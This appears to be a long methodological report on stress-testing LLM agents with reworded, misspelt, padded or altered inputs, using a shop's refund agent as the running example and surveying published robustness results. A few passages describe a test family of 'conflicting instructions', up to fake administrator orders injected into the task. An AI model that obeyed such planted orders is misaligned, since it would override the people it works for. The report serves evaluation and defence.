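The Princeton fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls, then made up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see a fault in about 2.1% of its calls. In Gupta's experiment, the software was set to introduce a fault into 17.5% of calls. Nine in ten of the Princeton faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and server errors.

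The format changes kept the information intact. The software might rename flight_number to flightNumber or change 14:00 to 2:00 PM. It translated renamed parameters back before they reached the tool. Current models evidently handle these changes well, which fits the small effect Xiong and colleagues found for renamed fields. But the test doesn't cover false or missing information, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents will encounter other changes too.

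The paraphrases may have been harder to handle than the tool faults. GPT-4o wrote them with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. It was told to keep all the information, but the only automatic check described was a filter for very short texts, so some paraphrases may have lost a detail. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept this style in later messages, so the agent faced unusual wording throughout the conversation but tool faults only occasionally.

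### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What did more damage |
|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Missing information in the request, followed by wrong data types in tool descriptions |
| Gupta | Rewording and tool faults about equally |
| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | Changes to written procedures |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | Missing information in the request |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Rewording |

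Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the agent could tell that something had gone wrong. *AgentCheck* tested five agent set-ups ten times on each type of fault. They passed an average of 8.6 to 10.0 times when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 times when a tool returned poor data. An agent can retry after a timeout, but a plausible wrong date gives it no reason to. Gupta's results don't fit this pattern, since incomplete replies did less harm than rate limits, but the difference was only three runs in 80.

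The studies also change the request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues tried to keep all the information in it, while two of the four request changes that Xiong and colleagues made removed some. Both kinds of change are realistic, but the failures they expose need different fixes. An agent that misreads texting style needs to interpret messages better, while one that invents a missing order number needs to ask for it.

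There is also no common scale for the size of a change. Nobody knows how many typing mistakes are equivalent to a timeout in one call out of five, so a researcher can make either kind of change look worse by making it larger. Only measuring how often each problem occurs in actual use could settle which matters more for a given agent. For example, the shop could count how many of its customers leave out the order number and how often its order system returns an incomplete record.

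### Whether to test the agent or repair the tools

The shop has some control over its own tools, though not over how its customers write. A few lines of ordinary code could reject any date not in the form 2026-06-03 before it reaches the agent. That would take less work and be more dependable than testing whether the agent can interpret every date format. Xiong and colleagues recommend similar measures, including automatic checks on data types and a single format for tool results.

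Such checks can't detect a wrong date in the right format or an old refund policy filed beside the new one. They may also be impossible to add if another company runs the tool. Testers should therefore focus on problems that simple checks would miss, particularly false, missing or outdated information that arrives without an error message.

Some of these tests need a new expected outcome. If the order record has no purchase date, the agent should look for it elsewhere, ask the customer or refer the claim to staff, rather than simply approve the refund as it did in the original case. The team has to decide in advance which of these responses count as a pass.

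Testing these responses often takes more than one message. According to the company, Spec27 was strongest on single-turn tests at launch and did not fully support multi-turn ones. A single-turn test can include tool calls, and a tester who controls the tools can alter their results. But the test ends with the agent's first reply, so it can show whether the agent asked for a missing order number but not whether it then used the number correctly. If the expected outcome is "approve", an exact-match check would count the agent's question as a failure.

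In a multi-turn test, another language model usually plays the customer who answers the agent, as in τ-bench. This model may word its answers differently each time, which adds to the variation between runs, so the tester needs more repeated runs to tell whether a tool fault or the simulated customer caused a failure.

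## Whether a changed input still asks for the same thing

A change in an agent's decision counts against it only if the changed input still has the same right answer. For example, a careless paraphrase might turn a valid claim for a cracked kettle into one the shop should refuse. An agent that refuses it has done its job, and the test is wrong.

When an agent is good, even a few bad variants can make most of the recorded failures false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants change the request, and the agent responds correctly to all 50. The test will wrongly count those responses as failures. If the agent also fails on 2% of the other 950, that adds 19 real failures, so 72% of the recorded failures will be false. This share grows as the agent improves. A guided search makes the problem worse because it favors variants that change the outcome, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that.

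### How a relation replaces a known answer

Metamorphic testing has faced this problem from the start. Chen, Cheung and Yiu noted in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) that testers rarely revisit tests that a program has passed. They proposed building new tests from these, on the assumption that the program still contains errors. Gold teaming starts from passed cases for much the same reason.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the program reports 78 miles, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The distance should be the same, although the route may differ. If the second answer is 81 miles, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the right distance. This works only if every road runs both ways. In a network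 with one-way streets, the return journey may be longer, and a tester who forgot this would report faults in a correct program.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication, which for two inputs is:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the original input, x₂ is the changed one, and f is the program. If Rᵢ holds between the inputs, Rₒ must hold between the outputs. In the kettle example, Rᵢ is "both messages make the same request" and Rₒ is "both messages get the same decision". Different decisions are evidence of a fault only if Rᵢ holds. A tester can make sure that it does when the inputs are numbers, but when they are messages in ordinary language, someone has to judge whether they make the same request.

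A relation compares only two replies, so it misses answers that are consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three language models, using questions with known answers to see what the relations missed. In about 37% of the tests, the model's answer to the original question didn't match the known answer. The relation still held in nearly three quarters of those tests, probably because the model often made a similar mistake on both inputs. An answer key would catch these mistakes, but someone has to decide the correct outcome for every original case, while a single relation can test any number of unlabelled inputs.

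### When the answer should change

Some relations require the output to stay the same, and others, like those in CheckList's directional tests, require it to change in a particular way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu described both kinds for a program that solves simultaneous equations. If the tester swaps two of the equations, the solution should stay the same. If she swaps two columns of coefficients, the two corresponding values in the solution should swap places.

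A relation can also set a limit instead of an exact result. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a web search, where adding a word should never produce more results. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so it passed.

For language tasks, Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers. The most common requirement was that the output stay the same, and the next most common was that it change. Requiring only a change is a weak test for the refund classifier, because "deny" and "needs_review" both differ from "approve". Naming the expected new label is better.

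Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits that usually changed the right answer. One edit turned "Should uniforms be worn at school" into "Should uniforms be banned at school", which reversed whether a given argument was for or against. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", because they change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every edited version right.

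A team can catch an agent that approves every message about a kettle by making edits that should change its decision. The team also needs paraphrases, which should leave the decision unchanged, because an agent that reacts to every change in wording may do well on the first kind of edit.

Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the job. Ribeiro and colleagues changed names in pairs of questions that a model had to classify as duplicates or not. Changing a name in both questions should leave the answer the same, but changing it in only one meant the questions were no longer duplicates. Even adding "not" can leave the right answer unchanged. In *When Claims Evolve* (2025), Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues studied software that finds existing fact-checks for claims on social media. "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" needs the same fact-check as "Covid-19 is only as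 deadly as the seasonal flu", although the two claims disagree.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) is inconsistent about which changes preserve meaning. Its summary says that all eight of its changes to science problems do, but its description of the method says that only seven do. The eighth, which adds a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception, is a control that alters the meaning. It was also the change that destabilised every family of models, so that finding is weak evidence that rewording alone destabilises them.

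### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

Under the shop's thirty-day limit, a customer who bought her kettle 29 days ago should get a refund, and one who bought it 31 days ago should not. Their messages can differ by only two characters, whereas a customer could reword half of her message and still be asking for the same thing.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) measures the size of a change as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that a standard comparison program matches between the two texts and T is their combined length. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1. This table applies the formula to the message "I bought a kettle from you 29 days ago and it arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?"

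| Change | Score | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Three typing mistakes: "bougth", "arived" and "mony" | 0.02 | Approve |
| "29 days" becomes "31 days" | 0.02 | Deny |
| "a kettle" becomes "a kettle and a toaster" | 0.07 | Ask which item arrived cracked |
| "The kettle I ordered 29 days ago came with a crack in it, so I would like a refund." | 0.49 | Approve |

The first two changes need opposite decisions but get the same score, so no limit on the score could admit the typing mistakes and exclude the new date.

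Many testers instead measure closeness with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. The more closely two texts are related, the more similar their lists should be. This method can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but it can miss a small change that reverses the right decision. Two messages about a cracked kettle that differ only in a date have the same subject and almost all the same words, so their lists may be very similar. The embedding also contains nothing about the shop's policy, so a change from 29 to 31 days won't necessarily alter the numbers more than a change from 12 to 14.

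Magomere and colleagues provide indirect evidence on negation and names. They edited claims and scored, from 0 to 100, how well each embedding model still found the right fact-check. With three general-purpose models, adding a single "not" raised the score by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and replacing at least one name lowered it by about 3 points. With the larger of two versions of Sentence-T5, adding "not" lowered the score by 27.2 points. They suggest that Sentence-T5 is more sensitive because its training used contradictory sentences as examples of texts that don't match. The general-purpose models' low sensitivity is useful for finding fact-checks but would be dangerous in a gold teaming filter. A tester should therefore try her own filter on a few pairs like the 29-day and 31-day messages before relying on it. She can also use ordinary code to compare numbers, names and words such as "not" separately.

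### How testers make variants

The simplest method is a rule that alters characters. *Perturbations*, a page in the documentation for the testing product H2O Eval Studio, lists rules that replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, delete characters, or imitate scanning errors. Such rules are easy to run and repeatable, but they don't account for which characters matter. In one test by Cho and colleagues, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which many people would struggle to read. A rule that alters digits could turn 29 days into 39. Testers can prevent such changes by protecting numbers, names and order references, and by limiting the mistakes in each word.

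Some tests replace whole words with synonyms from a list. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" usually have the same answer. But Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may make a film review more positive, which matters if the agent's job is to rate how positive the review is. A list can also supply a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, so that a customer asks for her "money rear" instead of her money back. To avoid this, Ribeiro and colleagues combined a dictionary of synonyms with a language model that suggested words to fit the sentence. H2O's software can also replace words with their antonyms, but H2O's documentation describes any flipped decision as a robustness problem, even though the agent ought to change its decision if "cracked" becomes "intact".

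With a template, the tester writes a sentence with gaps and lists what can fill each one. Ribeiro and colleagues turned "I didn't love the food" into a pattern with gaps for the negation, the verb and the thing, then generated every combination. A shop could use "I bought a {product} {number} days ago and it arrived {fault}". Twenty products, forty numbers and ten faults would make 8,000 messages, and a program could work out the right decision for most of them from the number of days. This makes templates good for testing limits such as the thirty-day rule. But some combinations will make no sense, like a gift card that arrived leaking, and others may fall under exceptions to the policy. All 8,000 messages would also have the same structure, so they would reveal little about how the agent handles customers who write differently.

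A language model can produce more natural variation. Cho and colleagues used one for their more complicated changes because its output is reliably grammatical. But a fluent rewrite may leave out a detail, add one, or make one less exact. If the model changes "29 days ago" to "about a month ago", the complaint sounds the same, but the shop can no longer tell whether the customer is within the limit. Such errors are harder to spot than "apitpul" because the sentence reads well.

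### A pipeline with automatic checks

Golsefid built one of the more thorough systems for making variants and rejecting bad ones. It starts with 100 school mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer. A language model produces variants in seven families at five levels of severity. It makes several attempts so that enough variants reach the intended level.

Each variant then goes through automatic checks. A structural check confirms that the numbers needed for the answer are still there. For four of the families, a language model also has to decide that the variant entails the original, which means that if the variant is true, the original must be true as well. A judge makes further checks suited to the family. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed:

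| Family | What changes | Checks on meaning beyond the structural check | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | The layout, with every word kept | None | 818 |
| Input quality | Spelling mistakes and corrupted words | Entailment and judge | 751 |
| Context load | More material on the same topic | Entailment and judge | 737 |
| Irrelevant context | Plausible sentences that don't affect the answer | Entailment and judge | 605 |
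| Conflicting instructions | Added orders that contradict the task | Judge | 600 |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Entailment and judge | 573 |
| Knowledge boundary | The problem no longer has an answer | Judge confirms that it has none | 389 |

The checks catch different errors. The structural check would reject a change from 29 to 31 days. It would accept a change from "three boxes with 4 apples each" to "three boxes with 4 apples", because the numbers are the same. The entailment check should reject that change, since the second phrase could mean four apples in total.

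Entailment in one direction does not rule out additions that change what the agent should do. "I bought a kettle 29 days ago, it arrived cracked, and you refunded me last week" entails the original complaint, but the shop should not refund the customer again. So the judge has to decide whether the added material is irrelevant.

The 78.9% is the share of candidates that passed the checks, so it doesn't measure how many of the admitted variants were sound. Golsefid did not compare the checks with human judgements and lists this as a limitation. The entailment check and the judge are both language models and may make the same mistake about a variant.

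### Requested and measured severity

A language model told to paraphrase a problem heavily may change only a few words. If Golsefid asks for severity level 3 and the result measures level 2, she therefore records it as level 2. Otherwise, the model being tested might seem to withstand heavy rewording that the generator never produced.

In five families, the level depends on the score in the kettle table, and each family has its own bands for converting scores to levels. Level 3 for spelling mistakes is therefore a different amount of change from level 3 for extra context, and the two may not be equally hard for a reader. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, which runs from mild suggestions containing words like "perhaps" to fake orders from an administrator. The levels in the knowledge boundary family are five kinds of unanswerable problem, not degrees of severity. This makes a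 "level 5" average across all the families hard to interpret, and the unanswerable problems account for much of the drop in accuracy at that level.

Besides accuracy, Golsefid summarises the results for each family by stability and collapse point. Stability is accuracy with each test weighted by its score. If a model solves a variant with a score of 0.1 and fails one with a score of 0.4, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. A model that solves 90% of the originals collapses at the first level where it solves fewer than 72%.

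Both measures help describe how a model performs as the text changes more. But stability gives little weight to short edits, even when they cause serious problems. A shop could instead report results by the number of typing mistakes or added sentences, which would be easier to compare with the mail it receives.

### When the right response is a question

Added context can make a clear request ambiguous. If the customer writes that she bought a kettle and a toaster and that "it" arrived cracked, the agent can't tell which item to refund. Asking her is better than guessing, so "approve" is no longer the right expected outcome.

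In Golsefid's study, a model that asks for a missing quantity gets full marks in the knowledge boundary family. In the six families meant to keep the original answer, only the right number counts. This is fair as long as the problems in those six families stay clear. If a variant became ambiguous and the checks missed it, a model that asked for clarification would get no marks, while one that guessed correctly would pass.

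The team should therefore mark which variants call for a question and what the agent should ask about. "Which item arrived cracked?" is more likely to help the customer than "Please provide more information." The team must also keep clear requests in the test and count unnecessary questions as failures. Otherwise, an agent could do well by questioning every customer.

### What human review adds

People can catch bad variants that automatic checks miss. In the study with 191 relations, Cho and two colleagues divided up 967 apparent violations and examined them by hand. They found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an input that had changed too much or too little. The 62% figure may not hold for violations in general, because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation. They also used an older language model to rewrite the inputs,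 and a current one might make fewer mistakes.

Repeated runs won't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in total with the same inputs. Of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. A consistent failure shows that the result isn't due to chance, but if the changed input is a different question, a reliable agent will give a different answer every time.

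Human review can also show whether an automatic filter is too strict. Magomere and colleagues used one language model to edit claims and another to check the edits. Human reviewers judged every edit the checker approved to be sound, but the checker approved only 55.67% of the sound edits. Losing the rest may be acceptable when variants are easy to make. But if the checker tends to reject unusual wording, the remaining variants will be easier than real messages, and the agent will look more robust than it is.

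Edits that should change the answer need more human work. Gardner and colleagues argue that these edits are hard to automate, because a program usually can't detect that the answer has changed unless it can already do the task. They estimate that an expert can write about 1,000 of them in roughly a week, though this varies a great deal between tasks. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because this biases the edits towards that model's weaknesses.

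The same advice makes sense for reviewing variants. A reviewer who knows that the agent refused a refund may look for a reason to excuse it, so it is better to show her only the changed message and the shop's policy and ask what the shop should do. If her decision matches the outcome expected for the original message, the variant is probably sound. If two reviewers disagree, the message may be ambiguous, and the team can remove it or count a clarifying question from the agent as the right response.

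A team that can't review every variant should start with the flips. In the worked example there were 23, so one person could read them all in less than an hour. But that person should also read a sample of the variants the agent passed. If a rewrite changed 29 days to 31 and the agent still approved the refund, the test would record a success, and someone who read only the flips would miss the mistake.

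## How much changes of wording degrade current systems

Even when every variant is sound, the expected number of failures depends heavily on the model. Two early, often-cited results are alarming. In newer tests, the strongest models usually lose a few points or nothing when someone rewords or misspells a request, while weaker ones can lose more than twenty. Most of these tests give a language model a single question and no tools, so they are better evidence about the model inside an agent than about the whole agent.

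### Two early results

A developer who asks a model to classify passages might label each one "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -", and put the answer on the same line or the next one. None of these choices should affect the model's answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tried ten such layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best layout and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the small open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions.

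Some of the gap between layouts may have come from the scoring. For most results, the researchers took whichever valid option the model gave the highest probability, rather than reading a written reply. Hua and colleagues later found that this method can exaggerate sensitivity. The gaps were even larger when the researchers checked whether the model's written reply began with the right answer, but that rule is also rigid, because a reply that begins "The answer is" counts as wrong. The figures therefore don't show how often a layout changed the model's actual choice.

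In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that can solve a school mathematics problem can still solve it when its details change. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. On the original problems, 21 of the models scored towards the high end of their range on the new sets, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into their training data.

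The gap between the best and worst of the 50 sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Luck alone could produce gaps this large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems would differ by about 18 points.

Accuracy fell most when a problem included a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also did much worse. Providing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem helped some models but not others.

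### The same problems with newer models

The kiwi remark resembles the working toaster in the kettle request, so it matters whether newer models still make this mistake. Golsefid used the same 100 problems in August 2026, though with her own added sentences. She tested o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, two general-purpose models, and phi4-mini, a small open model:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
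|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspelt or corrupted words | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| More material on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

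The first row of the table shows ordinary accuracy. The others show her stability measure, which gives more weight to heavier changes. She reports no confidence intervals, and all the variants come from the same 100 problems. With a sample of that size, a score near 94% has a margin of error of about five points, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

The two strongest models handled the first five kinds of change well. They lost at most 2.6 points and sometimes gained slightly. Neither fell below 80% of its original accuracy on these changes at any level of severity. GPT-4o mini fell below that mark at the lightest level of irrelevant sentences, and phi4-mini did so at the second of five levels of misspelling. Oddly, phi4-mini, the weakest model, coped with the irrelevant sentences that made GPT-4o mini lose 21 points. A team choosing a model therefore can't assume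 that the one with the better overall score will also handle rambling customers better.

Conflicting instructions did the most damage to the two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini, but only the most extreme level, which includes fake orders from an administrator, pushed them below 80%. Such orders are closer to an attack than to anything a customer would write by accident, so this is weak evidence that ordinary variation makes strong models fail.

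Average accuracy declined gently over the first four levels of severity and then dropped sharply at the fifth, largely because of the unanswerable problems. At that level, o4-mini scored 65%. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the models pointed this out or declined to answer in 92% to 95% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, phi4-mini pointed this out or declined to answer in 47% of cases, and the other three models did so in only 7% or 8%. A shop might test its agent for this weakness with a message from a customer who says her kettle arrived two days before she ordered it.

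### Small edits to business requests

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on tasks closer to an agent's work than school mathematics. The models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and extracted details from requests. The researchers, who work at the software company ServiceNow, generated the inputs from 420 IT problems.

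A judge compared the replies to the original and changed versions of each input and decided whether their content differed. If it did, the researchers checked whether quality had also changed, for instance because one summary was less complete. The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of pairs in which both content and quality changed. An improvement lowers the score as much as a deterioration does, so the score measures consistency rather than accuracy.

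The study has a control that many others lack, because the researchers also sent each model the same prompt twice:

| Model | Same prompt again | Spelling, tone and similar edits | Parts of the prompt moved | Reply format changed | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
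| GPT OSS 120B | 93.5 | 88.2 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 79.2 |

Small edits to the prompt changed the quality of GPT 5.2's replies in 9.3% of pairs, but resending the same prompt changed it in 6.7%, so the edits account for only about 2.6 points. The difference was 16.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 8.8 points across all eleven models.

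Each score is an average over five runs. Most varied by less than a point or two between runs, but GPT OSS 120B's score when parts of the prompt were moved had a standard deviation of 20.9 points, so its average of 73.0 is unreliable on its own.

Bogavelli and colleagues report that minor changes reduced performance by up to 40 points. The largest drop for a whole category of changes was Llama 3.1 8B's, from 92.8 to 53.4, when the material was in one language and the reply had to be in another. Requiring a reply in a different language is more than a minor change, and the score doesn't show how many of the changed replies were worse.

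The format changes alter the developer's instructions but not the customer's message. In one example, a model that has been summarising chats in prose must instead return the summary in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. GPT 5.2 scored 91.5 with JSON, close to its score for a repeated prompt, while Gemma 3 12B scored 73.7. Some models that did well with JSON did much worse with another format. Ministral 3 8B scored 92.0 with JSON but 58.0 with YAML, a similar format, and Mistral Small scored 85.6 with JSON but 35.0 with XML. A shop that changes the format of its agent's output should therefore rerun its tests, even if nothing else has changed.

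### Steady scores and changing answers

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) measured accuracy and consistency separately, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others. It tested nine open models, mostly from 2024, with ten versions of the instructions for each of three benchmarks. Depending on the model, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst version ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.5 to 10.6 on AGIEval, which are both multiple choice. On MATH, where models write out their own answers, the gap ranged from 2 to 7.9 points.

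To measure consistency, the researchers took every pair of answers to the same question and calculated the share that agreed. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If nine are the same and one is different, 36 pairs agree and the consistency rate is 80%. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate on average than its predecessor, Llama-3 70B, but slightly less consistent (70.8% against 72%).

Much of this inconsistency had little to do with wording. Across five runs of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro with the same instructions, accuracy varied by only 2.3 points, but just 54.4% of the pairs of answers agreed. On MATH, the highest consistency any model reached was 69.8% across different instructions and 74.6% across reruns. The reruns used a setting that deliberately adds randomness, so they may exaggerate how much a model varies in normal use.

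Changing the order of the answer options could also change the gap between two models' scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B led the 70B version by 1 point with one order and by 12 with another. A shop whose agent chooses from a list of labels could test for this by putting "deny" before "approve".

The scores in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* are harder to interpret. De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven open models 19 science problems, each in an unchanged copy and seven altered versions, and ran each version once. They measured how similar each reply was to a reference solution with an embedding model, and called a reply stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. The share of stable replies ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These percentages match counts out of 152 (19 problems in eight versions), so they appear to include the unchanged copies.

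The score does not measure accuracy, because embeddings can miss small but important differences, such as one wrong figure. The models also ran at a setting that adds randomness, so some replies would have changed without any rewording. Still, presenting a problem as an exam question or a business case made little difference to most models, while reordering its facts lowered the average score by 0.27 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1.

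### The same task with different material

Even if the instructions stay the same, a model may do better with some kinds of material than others. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The lists ranged from fewer than 20 items to about 600. The models had to count every item, and no item appeared twice.

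The reported gap in accuracy between the type of item a model counted best and the type it counted worst was 41 points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Only o3's gap matches the claim in the paper's summary that frontier models vary by over 40%. The gaps are consistent with a sample of 80 lists per type. At that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of up to 14 points between the best and worst of six types, so the results for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 may not reflect a real difference.

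Ríos-García and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Telling o3 which character separated the items, or marking each item with tags, left its gap almost unchanged. When the lists contained equal amounts of text, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. That control is weaker than it looks, because 1,000 tokens hold roughly 24 chemical names but several hundred symbols, and longer lists are harder to count.

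This is a reason to test an agent on more than one kind of material, although it is not quite gold teaming, since a list of cities and a list of phone numbers are different inputs with different answers. An agent that correctly counts the products in an order may miscount the serial numbers, so the shop needs test cases with known answers for both.

### Which changes do the most damage

The studies measure three different things, which this table keeps apart:

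| Study | Replies that changed | Change in average score | Gap between best and worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | | | Median 7.5 points, largest 76 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | | Down by up to 65% with an irrelevant remark | About 12 to 15 points for two models |
| Nalbandyan and colleagues | 28% to 29% of answer pairs, for two 70B models on MMLU-Pro | | 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro |
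| De Zarzà and colleagues | 20% to 73% of similarity scores | | |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | 8% to 24% of pairs with small edits, 2% to 8% with none | | |
| Golsefid | | Down by 1.5 to 3.8 points with a paraphrase | |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | | | 6 to 41 points between types of item |

The last column compares averages, so it doesn't give worst-case success, which can be much lower because different cases can fail in different versions.

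Changing an input's content generally did more damage than changing its phrasing. Golsefid's models each lost less than four points when inputs were paraphrased, and edits to spelling, tone and the like did the least damage of any category in Bogavelli and colleagues' tests. Irrelevant material, conflicting instructions and a switch of language did more harm, at least to some models. Moving parts of the prompt also did more harm on average, even though it doesn't change the content. A team with little time could therefore test messages from customers who ramble or write in another language before testing typos.

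The airline and research tests by Rabanser and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, since paraphrases hurt those agents' performance more than tool faults did. But the simulated airline customer used odd wording throughout the conversation, and an agent that handles one odd message well may still lose track after several.

### Whether larger or newer models are steadier

Larger models are often more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but size is a poor guide when comparing families. In the ServiceNow tests, overall robustness rose from 84.4 for GPT 5 nano to 88.6 for GPT 5 mini and 91.0 for GPT 5.2, although GPT 5.2 is also a newer version. Gemma 3 rose from 75.9 for the 4B model to 79.5 for the 12B model. Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 despite being the same size, so training evidently matters a lot. Ministral also scored 2.1 points higher than GPT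 OSS 120B, but GPT OSS's own scores varied by more than that between runs.

De Zarzà and colleagues concluded, more surprisingly, that smaller models are steadier than larger ones in the same family. Only one of their three model pairs clearly supports this. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave stable replies 79.6% of the time and the larger Qwen model 69.7%, a difference of 15 replies out of 152. For gpt-oss, the larger model was steadier on all the main measures, with 64.5% stable replies against 27.0%, even though the paper describes this pair as another case of the smaller model doing better. The Hermes pair gave mixed results, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

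A small model can also be consistent because it repeats the same mistakes. Qwen-2 7B was the smallest model that Nalbandyan and colleagues tested and among the least accurate, but 92.5% of its answer pairs on MMLU-Pro agreed across reruns. The largest, Llama-3.1 405B, was the only one whose accuracy varied by less than five points on every benchmark. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, was no more consistent on MMLU-Pro than Llama-3.1 70B, and its accuracy varied more.

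Ríos-García and colleagues found that the models that counted most accurately on average also had the widest gaps in accuracy between types of item. They take this as a sign that stronger models are more fragile, but a weak model has less room for a gap. If it fails on nearly every long list, it will do about equally badly whether it is counting cities or phone numbers.

Newer models seem to handle ordinary wording better. Most models in 2024 failed to ignore remarks like the one about the kiwis, whereas three of the four in Golsefid's study barely reacted to irrelevant sentences. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested also did modestly better with paraphrases. But newer models are usually also more capable, and these studies can't separate the effect of newness from that of capability. Xu and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but mostly by removing or corrupting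 information. Together, these studies don't establish how models released since mid-2026 respond to changes in wording.

### Whether reasoning before answering helps

Many recent models can work through a problem before they reply. Writing down each step should make them less likely to use irrelevant details, such as the size of a kiwi. The results for o4-mini fit this idea, but it also started out as the most accurate of the models Golsefid tested. Another reasoning model, o1-mini, still subtracted the small kiwis.

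One prompt in *SCORE* told the models to reply with only a single letter. It lowered every model's accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They had not designed the prompt to do harm, and they call the result curious. The instruction probably stopped the models from working through the question first. If so, a developer who tells an agent to return only "approve", "deny" or "needs_review" may make its decisions worse while making them easier to score. The developer could instead let the agent reason first and put the label on the last line.

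The other studies included reasoning models, but they provide limited evidence about the effect of reasoning. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its lowest reasoning setting. De Zarzà and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut DeepSeek-R1 off before it finished. The limit could partly explain why the model was sensitive to the order of facts.

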